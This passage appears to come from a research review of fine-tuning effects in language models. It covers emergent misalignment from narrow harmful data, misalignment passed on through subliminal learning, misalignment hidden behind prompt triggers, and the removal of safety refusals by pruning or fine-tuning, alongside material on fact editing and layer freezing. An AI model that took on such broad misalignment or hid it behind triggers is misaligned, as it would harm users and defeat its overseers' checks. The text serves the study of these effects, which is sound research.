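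This effect, called emergent misalignment, isn't limited to one model or training method. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in a model with only 0.5 billion weights, and after training with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) also reports it after reinforcement learning.

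Harmless training data can also misalign a model. Woodruff reported in 2025 that a model can become misaligned after learning to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Li, Dai and colleagues repeated this with a Qwen model in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). The training shifted the model's internal states in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice did, with a similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical directions.

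Subliminal learning is a related effect in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. A student model trained on sequences of numbers came to prefer owls because the teacher model that wrote the numbers preferred owls. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) passed on misalignment through harmless prompts in three ways. The student either imitated the teacher's answers, learned the teacher's full probabilities for every next token, or wrote its own answers and had the teacher only score the tokens. The third method passed on more misalignment than imitation did. Training a model on its own answers tends to reduce forgetting, but here it did not stop the student from inheriting the teacher's misalignment.

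### Why the broad lesson can be easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on insecure code could learn only to write insecure code, or it could learn to be harmful in general. Both fit the training examples. Soligo and others (2026) argue that models learn the general behavior because that solution has lower loss and is more stable.

A two-weight example shows how that can happen. Give every answer a score for how harmful it is. All questions draw on a general weight $g$, which counts double, and programming questions also draw on a weight $c$ of their own. Both weights start at zero, and the training examples call for a score of 3 on programming questions:

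$$2g + c = 3$$

Gradient descent moves $g$ twice as fast as $c$, because $g$ has twice the effect, and stops at a broad solution, $g = 1.2$ and $c = 0.6$. An unrelated question, which depends on $2g$ alone, now scores 2.4. The narrow solution, $g = 0$ and $c = 3$, would have left that question at zero, but its squared changes sum to 9, compared with 1.8 for the broad solution. If that sum were limited to 1.8, changing $c$ alone would raise the score on programming questions to only 1.3, so the loss would be higher.

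The example assumes that pretraining gave the model a strong general representation of harmful behaviour. Wang and colleagues found something like this in GPT-4o, where the fine-tuning activates internal features that they describe as a misaligned persona.

Li and colleagues doubt that the model takes on a general persona. They trained six models on four kinds of harmful data, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 everyday prompts. The closer a prompt lay to the training data in the *original* model's internal states, the more harmful the answer was after training. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. Original models told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20. Distance also did not predict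 how rewording a prompt would change the answer. Even so, the result is close to what the overlap rule predicts.

Two prompts are often similar in this sense because they make the same kind of request. Askin and colleagues trained models on bad answers in 12 combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summary). The misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. Training a model on bad medical advice would therefore harm its financial advice more than its summaries of medical texts. Li and colleagues found that rewriting the same content in another format, such as presenting medical advice as code, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

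The effect also depends on details nobody chose deliberately. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on sound advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples and to resist a second round of bad advice, but the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. Askin and colleagues report that good answers on almost any topic and task restored their models, so the recovery may be real even if its speed is uncertain.

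### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt found that training on insecure code caused more emergent misalignment with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, the opposite of what we would expect if the misalignment came from changing too many weights. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 answers from the original experiment with either rank-32 LoRA or full fine-tuning, using the same prompts, batch size and number of steps. Over four training runs and 3,200 answers per method, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The rates were 1.8% and 0.1% when they started from the model before post-training, and 3.5% and 0.1% when both methods used the same software and learning rate.

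The fully fine-tuned model did learn the task, as its rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% early in training to about 11% at the end. But it tended to answer ordinary questions in code, which could have hidden misalignment that prose answers would have shown. Drake and Eberstadt checked this in a related coding model by asking it to reason before answering. The share of answers in prose rose from about a quarter to about 90%, and at most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

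Bad medical advice gave a different result. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers in a separate set of single runs.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1 | 22.1 |
| Good medical advice | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The effects of openly harmful data therefore spread widely under both methods, but they didn't spread further when the data looked more harmful. On a 100-point scale of explicit harm, Drake and Eberstadt's raters gave bad medical advice 48, risky financial advice 53 and reckless advice about extreme sports 66. The rate of misaligned answers after full fine-tuning fell as these scores rose, from 21.7% for medical advice to 13.9% for financial advice and 6.4% for extreme sports.

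They also ruled out the size of the weight change as the explanation for the code result. When they penalised distance from the original weights during full fine-tuning, the model no longer learned to write insecure code, but misaligned answers stayed at about 1% or less.

The paper attributes this to two factors, how far the task is from general misbehaviour and how much freedom the training method has. Insecure code is far from general misbehaviour, and full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn a separate solution for it, while a low-rank adapter relies on the model's existing general tendency to misbehave. Bad medical advice is so close to general misbehaviour that the model learns both, whatever the method. In support of this explanation, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3% as the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 64.

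The evidence for this account is incomplete. The higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data better, so their results may reflect more thorough training rather than greater freedom. Drake and Eberstadt's direct measure of distance barely separates code from medicine. They do show that, before training, pushing the model's internal states towards misalignment lowers its loss on insecure code, so misalignment could be a shortcut. But the same push also lowers the loss on *secure* code, by about 70% as much, and training on secure code didn't misalign the model.

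The contrast between the methods may not hold elsewhere either. In Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA on insecure code produced few misaligned answers at any rank. Drake and Eberstadt call their work a case study of one model family, and one of their five LoRA runs on the 32-billion-parameter model showed no effect. Still, their work is a clear counterexample to the idea that training fewer parameters limits what a model learns to the training task.

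### Inoculation

The easiest remedy that Drake and Eberstadt tried was inoculation, which Tan and others introduced in 2025. It leaves the training method unchanged and adds a line to each training prompt to explain the bad behaviour. In Drake and Eberstadt's prompts, the line described the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. The test prompts do not include this line.

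The two-weight example suggests why this narrows what the model learns. A model that reads a request for insecure code is already likely to write some. If the request alone brings the score to 2.5, training only has to add the remaining 0.5. The general weight then rises to 0.2 instead of 1.2, and the unrelated question scores 0.4 instead of 2.4. The model can also associate the rest of the behaviour with the added line, which ordinary prompts don't contain. Slocum and colleagues' document tag may work similarly, by giving the model something other than ordinary conversation to associate with the implanted fact.

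With inoculation, the LoRA model's misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to none out of 800, and two further runs gave the same result. In the model before post-training, they fell from 4.3% to 1.0%. The code also became more coherent, and the share of coherent programs that were insecure fell from about 28% to 10%. The drop in insecure code is welcome if such code was in the data by accident, but it would be a drawback for an engineer who wanted the model to show the trained behaviour without the extra line.

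Behaviour tied to a line in the prompt may also return when a user writes something similar. Dubiński and others reported in 2026 that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers, so a model with a low misalignment score on eight ordinary questions may still be misaligned.

Drake and Eberstadt also tried blocking the misaligned direction in the model's internal states during training. With insecure code and LoRA, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they blocked a random direction. With bad medical advice and full fine-tuning, they steered the model away from the direction, and misaligned answers rose from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion one. They suggest that training compensated for the steering by pushing harder along the direction, because here the direction was part of what the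 model had to learn.

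## Are facts stored in particular layers?

Freezing some layers can protect old facts selectively only if those facts depend on some layers more than others. Editing methods that change a single layer rely on a similar assumption. Researchers have tested this assumption by tracing where a model retrieves a fact it already knows, and by training one part of a model at a time to see which parts learn new facts.

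### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tracing method that compares three runs of a model on the same sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right continuation is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence as usual, and the software saves the internal state at every token and layer.
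2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before they reach the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the software replaces one internal state with its saved clean version and lets the later layers run normally. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information the answer depends on.

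Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where the information about the fact passes through the model.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring one state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs accounted for most of this effect. Restoring their contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence, just before the answer.

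Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts. When the model reaches the end of a name, these MLPs add information about the subject to the internal state, and attention later copies it to the end of the sentence. In tests on 100 entities, *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) also reports that disabling MLPs disrupts recall more than disabling attention.

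Meng and colleagues hypothesized that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. They tested this with ROME, a method that changes a fact by writing one new association into one MLP matrix. On average, the edits carried over to rephrased questions best when made in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

Layers 15 and 18 are close, but both results are averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing and editing also agree for individual facts. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, traced each one through the MLPs, and used ROME to overwrite it at nine layers. If it helps to edit a fact where the model stores it, the edits should work best where tracing finds the fact.

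They scored tracing by the share of the lost probability it recovered. In one example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that brought it back to 0.462 would score 0.5. They scored editing by the share of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that it achieved, so an edit that raised this probability from 0.02 to 0.51 would also score 0.5.

At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing scores raised this only to 94.8%.

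These last figures may slightly understate how useful tracing is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation in scores probably came from the gap between that layer and the others, leaving little for tracing to explain.

Further experiments left more room for tracing to help. Hase and colleagues used four editing methods: ROME, a related editor called MEMIT that spreads its change over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent layers, with a limit on how far each weight could move. They also tried five goals:

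- inserting a false answer;
- bringing back the answer that the model gave when the subject was noisy;
- erasing the right answer;
- making the right answer more probable;
- getting the right answer in spite of the noise.

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer correctly despite the noise, a task that closely resembles tracing but has little practical use.

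The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, another tracing method, and scores for paraphrases and neighbouring facts. However, the experiments covered only edits to MLP layers in models with at most 6 billion weights.

Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, found a similar mismatch in a six-layer model they trained from scratch on invented facts. Fine-tuning only the MLP or only the attention part of one layer was enough to change a fact while keeping the rest. Tracing correctly identified the first layer as the best place for ROME edits, but it was a worse guide to fine-tuning, where changing the last layers preserved more of the other facts.

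Even when tracing correctly identifies where a model retrieves a fact, it can be a poor guide to where to change it. Each layer adds its output to a running total that passes up through the network. Suppose that, for the question about Halden's chief executive, a positive total produces "Maria Lund" and a negative one produces "Tomas Reyes". Layer 5 adds 4 and the other layers add nothing, so tracing will find layer 5. But an engineer can also change the answer by training layer 9, which originally added nothing, to add −6. The total is then −2, and the model answers "Tomas Reyes".

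Hase and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Real layers are less independent than those in the example, because each layer's output depends on what earlier layers have added.

In the example, layer 5 still adds 4 in favour of Lund after the edit. If later training weakens layer 9's contribution from −6 to −3, the total becomes 1 and the model gives the old answer again. The choice of layer may therefore have little effect on whether an edit works at first but more on whether it lasts.

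### Training one part at a time

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how many parts of a model can learn new facts. In each of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, they trained the whole layer, its attention part, its MLP, or one of two matrices within the MLP: the up-projection, which expands the internal state, and the down-projection, which compresses it again. They trained each of these 160 locations separately on the same 1,000 facts from zsRE, a set of questions to which editing researchers have attached false answers so that a model can't already know them.

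The model learned the new answers nearly perfectly at almost every training location. The choice of location had more effect on paraphrases and on general abilities, which the sweep measured with tests of mathematics, exam knowledge and translation. Training early layers, roughly 3 to 8, gave the highest accuracy on rephrased questions. Accuracy was lower for the middle layers, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Training early or late layers also preserved general abilities well, and later layers preserved them best. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP helped with paraphrases, while training a single MLP matrix did less damage to general abilities.

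The overall pattern was similar in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, but the best compromise differed. Yang and colleagues chose the down-projection matrix in layer 22 for Llama and layer 6 for Qwen, and all of layer 23 for Mistral. The Llama matrix has about 59 million weights, or 0.7% of the model. They also tried training several layers or the entire model, but left both methods out of the comparison because both performed poorly and damaged general abilities.

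In conference slides with the same title, Yang (2026) presents the success at almost every location as a challenge to the idea that knowledge is localized. The challenge is only indirect, because the sweep shows where a model can learn a new fact, which need not be where it stores its old ones.

Location can make a larger difference when training is limited. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught 25 synthetic facts to Llama 3.1 8B using LoRA adapters in either all layers or only an early, middle or late quarter of the layers. They chose the smallest amount of training data that worked well when all layers had adapters.

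On new wordings of the trained facts, accuracy was 90% with adapters in all layers, 52% in late layers and 32% in early ones. On questions that applied the facts in new ways, accuracy was 82%, 63% and 20%, respectively. Late adapters did better than early ones on these questions in all five models tested. But late adapters were 24 points better than adapters in all layers at not applying a fact where it didn't belong.

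These results don't necessarily contradict the sweep of 160 locations. Ramnauth and Scassellati used small adapters and limited training data, while Yang and colleagues trained whole matrices over repeated passes. A layer may be able to learn a fact but need more training to do so.

### One fact at a time or all together

Yang and colleagues also found that the usual way of testing fine-tuning as an editing method understated how well it works. Earlier studies trained a model on each fact until the model had learned it, then moved on without returning to it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning cycles through all the examples several times.

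They compared the two orders with the other settings kept the same. The table shows the zsRE results for FT-M, which fine-tunes existing weights on the whole answer, and AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks. Before editing, it was 57.3 for Llama, 44.8 for Mistral and 58.5 for Qwen.

| Method and model | New answers, fact by fact | New answers, cycled | General ability, fact by fact | General ability, cycled |
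|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M, Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 99.7 | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| FT-M, Mistral 7B | 41.1 | 100.0 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| FT-M, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.7 | 99.8 | 25.4 | 34.3 |
| AdaLoRA, Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 90.5 | 44.8 | 49.9 |
| AdaLoRA, Mistral 7B | 2.5 | 88.5 | 25.4 | 41.3 |
| AdaLoRA, Qwen2.5 7B | 3.4 | 90.6 | 53.5 | 51.2 |

To see what went wrong, they divided 1,000 facts into five groups. With fact-by-fact training, the model learned each group well, then lost part of it while learning later groups. With cycling, all five groups improved together.

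The two-weight store shows why. Correcting the Halden answer to 5 raised the Orrin answer from 2 to 3.8. Suppose the training set also contains the Orrin question, with 2 as the right answer. Training on that question next returns the Orrin answer to 2 but lowers the Halden answer to 3.92. Fact-by-fact training stops there. Cycling through both questions again brings the Halden answer to 4.61 after the second pass and 4.86 after the third, because each further pass removes 64% of the remaining error.

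Cycling reaches the solution that preserves the answer about Orrin because the loss now includes that question. The loss still doesn't include the question about the river in Norway, and this solution makes the model answer it incorrectly. Cycling keeps the training facts from overwriting one another, but it doesn't protect anything outside the training set.

The table shows the same limit, since cycling alone greatly lowered most of the models' general ability. To fix this, Yang and colleagues averaged each step over a batch of facts instead of using a single fact. Their final method, LocFT-BF, combines cycling, batches and a well-chosen location.

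After 3,000 edits from zsRE, a Llama model trained this way gave the new answer 99.0% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the best of six specialised editors. Its general ability score was 57.0, almost the same as before. On 3,000 real facts from Wikipedia that the model hadn't known, it gave the new answer 98.9% of the time, and 73.8% when the questions were rephrased.

They then increased the number of zsRE edits to 100,000 in Llama and Qwen. The success rate stayed nearly perfect and general abilities held up, although accuracy on rephrased questions declined. General abilities fell sharply after 20,000 edits with the two rival editors they tested at this scale. LocFT-BF also worked in a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, which learned 99.3% of 1,000 facts while its general ability score fell from 64.8 to 63.9.

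### What the 100,000 edits leave untested

The strongest reply to the criticism of fine-tuning is that ordinary gradient descent, restricted to a small part of a model, can teach it 100,000 new answers without much harm to its general abilities. But Yang and colleagues fully measured only two of the five tests of targeted control, the first (whether the change takes hold) and the fourth (whether general abilities survive). They also measured part of the second (whether the change carries over to paraphrases and consequences).

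For the second test, they checked whether the model could answer paraphrased questions about the edited facts, but not whether it could work out the facts' consequences. After 3,000 edits, Llama got 75.8% of the rephrased zsRE questions right but only 33.2% of those from CounterFact, another set of false facts. CounterFact's rephrased questions are unusually hard because they put irrelevant text in front of the original question instead of rewording it.

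*EtCon* (2025) reports that FT-M scored only 18.8% with Llama 3 and 21.8% with Qwen2.5 when questions required reasoning from the edited facts. In an experiment by Iofinova and Alistarh, some facts followed from others, as a person's city might follow from their employer. Fine-tuning the model on a new "employer" almost never changed the "city". However, their small model seemed to have memorised many of these facts separately, so larger models may do better.

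Yang and colleagues didn't run the fifth test, whether the change lasts, because they never trained the edited models on anything else afterwards. Their experiment with five groups suggests that later training on new facts alone could overwrite the old ones. They say cycling can incorporate new facts as they arrive, but an engineer with a few updates each week might have to keep the earlier facts in the training set.

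They also left out the third test, locality, and used general benchmarks instead, arguing that these measure damage more directly and rigorously. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) ran the locality test on their own 3,000-edit runs of LocFT-BF and compared LocFT-BF with a new method. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, which scored 62.1 on general ability before editing. "Other answers kept" is the share of answers to questions outside the edits that stayed the same.

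| Facts and method | New answers | Rephrased questions | Other answers kept | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| CounterFact, KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |
| zsRE, LocFT-BF | 99.9 | 89.2 | 51.2 | 62.1 |
| zsRE, KLOD | 99.9 | 86.9 | 86.5 | 61.4 |

The CounterFact result for LocFT-BF may exaggerate the problem. General ability fell by 20 points in this run, whereas Yang and colleagues reported almost no loss after 3,000 edits from the same collection, possibly because the settings here were more aggressive. The zsRE result is harder to dismiss. Almost half of the other answers changed even though general ability stayed the same, so benchmark scores can't replace a test of locality.

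CounterFact is also the stricter test. Its questions about unedited facts concern subjects similar to the edited one, such as other Seattle landmarks after an edit that changes the Space Needle's location. Meng and colleagues chose similar subjects because damage is most likely among neighbouring facts. They found that zsRE, whose questions about unedited facts cover a much wider range, hardly detects this damage. The overlap rule predicts the same difference.

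KLOD improved locality by changing the loss, while still training the same matrix in layer 22 on the same facts. Training stops raising a new answer's probability once it reaches 0.85, and a penalty discourages changes to the relative probabilities of the other possible tokens. The gain was substantial, but more than half of the neighbouring answers on CounterFact still changed. In Qwen, KLOD kept only 29.5% of the neighbouring answers, compared with 8.1% for LocFT-BF.

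### Editing where a model looks up a fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that location matters. They argue that causal tracing tends to pick out parts of a model that turn stored information into an answer, because these parts strongly affect the output. The information itself enters earlier, in a stage they call fact lookup, when certain MLPs add facts about a subject to the model's internal state.

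They tested two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B on facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers to identify the sport from the internal states after each layer, then chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. They fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to make the model associate 16 or 64 athletes with a wrong sport. The loss also included other facts and general text, to limit side effects. They compared this with training the whole model, parts chosen by causal tracing, or random parts with as many weights as the lookup MLPs.

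The lookup edits had the clearest advantage when the question format changed to multiple choice, where they beat the other edits by more than 40% in accuracy on the new answers. They were also harder to reverse. When Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes, as much as 63% of the old information about the other half came back after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. After the tracing-guided edits, classifiers could still predict the original sport from early layers almost perfectly.

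These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. In the example with the running total, layer 5 looks up the fact. Training layer 9 changes the answer but leaves the name Maria Lund in layer 5, while training layer 5 could remove it. Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether the new answer appeared, which training either layer can achieve. Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old answer was still available. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, and found that training the layers it picks often worked no better than training the whole model.

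The advantage of lookup edits varied between tasks. For example, most locations worked about equally well for changing the sport of every basketball player. On CounterFact, lookup edits again did best on multiple-choice questions and caused slightly fewer errors about neighbouring facts, but hardly any old answers came back after retraining with any method, so that test couldn't distinguish between them.

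The lookup stage is also harder to find for most facts than for sports. The classifiers had only three sports to distinguish, whereas a chief executive could be almost anyone. The engineer at Halden would need something like the method Guo and colleagues used for CounterFact. That method disturbs one connection between components at a time to find the MLPs that supply the answer.

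## What does freezing layers protect?

A frozen layer keeps its weights, but its effect on the model's answers can still change if fine-tuning alters the earlier layers that produce its input or the later layers that transform its output.

### Fixed weights, changing answers

Suppose a network has two layers, $f_1(x) = ax$ and $f_2(h) = h^2$, where $a$ starts at 1. An input of 3 reaches the second layer as 3, and the output is 9. An engineer then freezes the second layer and trains the first until $a$ is 2. The second layer still squares whatever it receives, but the input 3 now reaches it as 6, so the output is 36.

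Freezing the first layer instead doesn't protect the answer either. Suppose the second layer is $f_2(h) = ch^2$, with $c$ starting at 1. If training raises $c$ to 4, the output for 3 is again 36. The first layer still outputs 3, so the early representation is unchanged, and any other part of the network that uses it will work as before. But the change to the second layer applies to every input, so all the non-zero outputs have quadrupled.

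Freezing affects how far training on one question moves the answer to another. The overlap between two questions is a sum with one term for each trainable weight, so freezing a weight removes its term. Suppose the lower half of a model contributes 1 to the Halden question's overlap with itself and 0.6 to its overlap with the Orrin question, while the upper half contributes 1 and 0.2. If the engineer raises the Halden answer by 3 through small weight changes, the Orrin answer moves by 3 times the overlap between the two questions, divided by the Halden question's overlap with itself.

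| Part trained | Halden's overlap with itself | Overlap with Orrin | Change in the Orrin answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Upper half only | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lower half only | 1 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Freezing the lower half of the layers reduces the side effect by 50%. Freezing the upper half increases it by 50%, because all the learning then has to happen in the lower half. The question about the river in Norway would have its own overlaps, so the best half to freeze for Orrin could be the wrong one for the river.

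### Evidence from image models

Full fine-tuning can spoil good representations. The clearest account of this is *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), which compared full fine-tuning of image classifiers with training only the last layer. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate on test images similar to the training images (85% against 83%) but less accurate on different ones, such as sketches instead of photographs (59% against 66%).

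A small example shows the cause. The first layer computes $h = b_1x + b_2y$, and the last layer multiplies $h$ by $v$. All three weights start at 1. The correct output is $4(x + y)$, but $y$ is zero in every training example. Training only the last layer raises $v$ to 4, which gives the correct output for all inputs. Training everything raises both $v$ and $b_1$ to 2, which gives the correct output on the training examples because their product is 4. But $b_2$ stays at 1, because an input of zero gives it no gradient. For the input $x = 0$, $y = 1$, the network outputs 2 instead of 4.

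Freezing works here because the first layer is already right. When the pretrained representations were poorer, or the new images differed little from the training images, full fine-tuning could do better than freezing on both sets. Kumar and colleagues also found that training the last layer first and then the whole network reduces the distortion without permanent freezing. This raised accuracy over ordinary full fine-tuning by 1 point on similar images and 10 points on different ones. In the example, $v$ would reach 4 in the first stage, leaving no error to change $b_1$ in the second. The classifiers in these experiments started with an untrained last layer, which makes the early errors large. A language model already has a trained output layer, so fine-tuning may cause less of this distortion.

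The last layer isn't always the best one to train. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained one block of layers at a time and froze the rest. The best block depended on what had changed in the data:

- When the images were corrupted, for example by noise, training the first block worked best. On one dataset it beat full fine-tuning by almost 3 percentage points.
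- When the categories stayed the same but their members changed, such as new kinds of vegetable, a middle block worked best.
- When the labels changed, as in a test that swapped label 0 with label 9, 1 with 8 and so on, the last layer worked best.

The network with $f_2(h) = h^2$ shows why training only the first layer can suit corrupted inputs. If a faulty camera doubles every input, a 3 arrives as a 6. Lowering $a$ to 0.5 turns it back into a 3, and the frozen second layer gives 9 again. But an undamaged 3 now produces 2.25. Lee and colleagues' results show that freezing can help a model adapt from little data, but not that the model retains what it could do before, because they measured accuracy only on the new kind of image.

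The Halden update doesn't fit any of the three cases. The question's wording is familiar, and one answer has to change while thousands of similar ones stay the same.

### Choosing layers in a language model

In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of which layers to train in language models and measured how much general ability the models retained. They first trained each layer of Llama-3.2-1B separately on mathematics problems. Both the improvement in mathematics and the loss of general ability varied by layer.

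Training every layer separately is too expensive as a way of choosing, so they looked for a shortcut. Their method, LS-LoRA, compares the internal state that enters a layer with the one that leaves it:

$$s = \frac{h_{\text{in}} \cdot h_{\text{out}}}{\|h_{\text{in}}\| \, \|h_{\text{out}}\|}$$

The cosine similarity between a layer's input and output is 1 if the layer leaves the direction of the state unchanged. A layer that turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.6, 0.8)$ scores 0.6, and one that turns it into $(0.96, 0.28)$ scores 0.96. Pang and colleagues average each layer's score over the last tokens of 100 prompts from the new task, then put LoRA adapters only in layers that score below 0.85. Computing the scores took 2.8 seconds on a model with 3 billion weights.

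These layers are chosen because the new task is more sensitive to their weights. Pang and colleagues measured this sensitivity with Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation also uses. Across four models and two tasks, the rank correlation between sensitivity and the similarity score ranged from −0.76 to −0.91. They also prove that a layer's sensitivity is at least $A(1 - s)$, but $A$ differs between layers, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the layer with the lowest score is the most sensitive.

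The table shows the average score on three tests of common sense after training on mathematics. The "random layers" column is a control with adapters in the same number of randomly chosen layers.

| Model | Before training | All layers | Random layers | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.1 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.0 | 25.4 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
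| Mistral-7B | 64.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 46.2 |

The comparison is fair because, for every model, the three ways of placing adapters led to mathematics scores within 1.6 points of one another. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 55.0 to 65.8 in mathematics with adapters in all layers and to 66.9 with adapters in the selected layers. Training all layers with a penalty for changing the weights protected common sense less well than placing adapters only in the selected layers. Llama-3.2-3B scored 50.9 on common sense with elastic weight consolidation and 52.5 with a simpler penalty.

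The control, which trains randomly chosen layers, separates the effect of training fewer layers from the effect of choosing them well. The choice hardly mattered on Llama-3.2-3B, where random layers recovered 12.9 of the 14.3 points that selected layers recovered, but it mattered a great deal on Mistral-7B, where they recovered only 1.5 of 9.2. Even with the selected layers, Mistral-7B lost 18 points on common sense.

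Training on code gave a similar ranking, with smaller gains. Training only selected layers led to common sense scores 1.2 to 6.2 points higher than training all layers did, and Mistral again ended about 20 points below its starting score.

The retention tests are narrow. ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and Social IQA are all multiple-choice, and they may measure something other than common sense. Llama-3-8B scored 32.0 before training, far below the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, but 61.7 after LoRA training on code. Programming exercises probably didn't teach it that much about everyday life. More likely, the original model often failed to answer in the expected form. After mathematics training in all layers, Llama-3-8B got 18.5% on Social IQA, where guessing among the three options would give 33%. Some of what LS-LoRA preserves may therefore be the ability to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected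 form, which resembles the "task alignment" that Zheng and colleagues found in their invented biographies.

Another result suggests that location is only part of the explanation. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts its adapters from the strongest components of each weight matrix. With PiSSA adapters in every layer, Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.0, practically its original score, and did as well on mathematics as with LoRA. Adapting only selected layers raised both scores further.

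LS-LoRA also chooses its layers by a similarity score that depends only on prompts from the new task, so it can find layers that learn mathematics efficiently but can't identify the ones that common sense depends on. It would choose the same layers if an engineer wanted to protect French or chemistry instead.

### Freezing to preserve refusals

Safety behaviour, meaning a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, makes it easier to test whether freezing can protect one chosen property. Fine-tuning often weakens this tendency, even when the training examples are harmless. Researchers have tried to prevent this by finding the weights responsible for refusals and freezing them.

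Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights behind refusals in Llama 2 chat models. They estimated how much removing each weight would disturb the model's refusals, then excluded the weights that also mattered for ordinary requests. This left about 3% of the model's weights. Removing them eliminated most refusals and left general ability largely intact, which seems to be the kind of separation that freezing requires.

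Yet when Wei and colleagues froze the weights that mattered most for refusals, it helped only against very small amounts of fine-tuning, and only if they froze more than half of the weights. The two results are compatible, because removing weights tests whether refusals need them, not whether changes to the rest of the model can override refusals. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old mechanism. The frozen weights may also receive different inputs, as the frozen layer did in the example with $h^2$.

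Other researchers did find that freezing layers can protect a model's safety. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defences against harmful fine-tuning, reports that Shen Li and others located "safety layers" in the middle of several models, such as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared the internal states that harmful and harmless prompts produce, and checked which layers, when scaled up or down, changed how often the model refused harmless requests. Freezing the safety layers during fine-tuning limited the loss of refusals without hurting performance on the new task. Zhao and others reported similar protection in 2025 from freezing selected neurons. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) reports that such methods keep a model's basic safety but limit how far the model can adapt.

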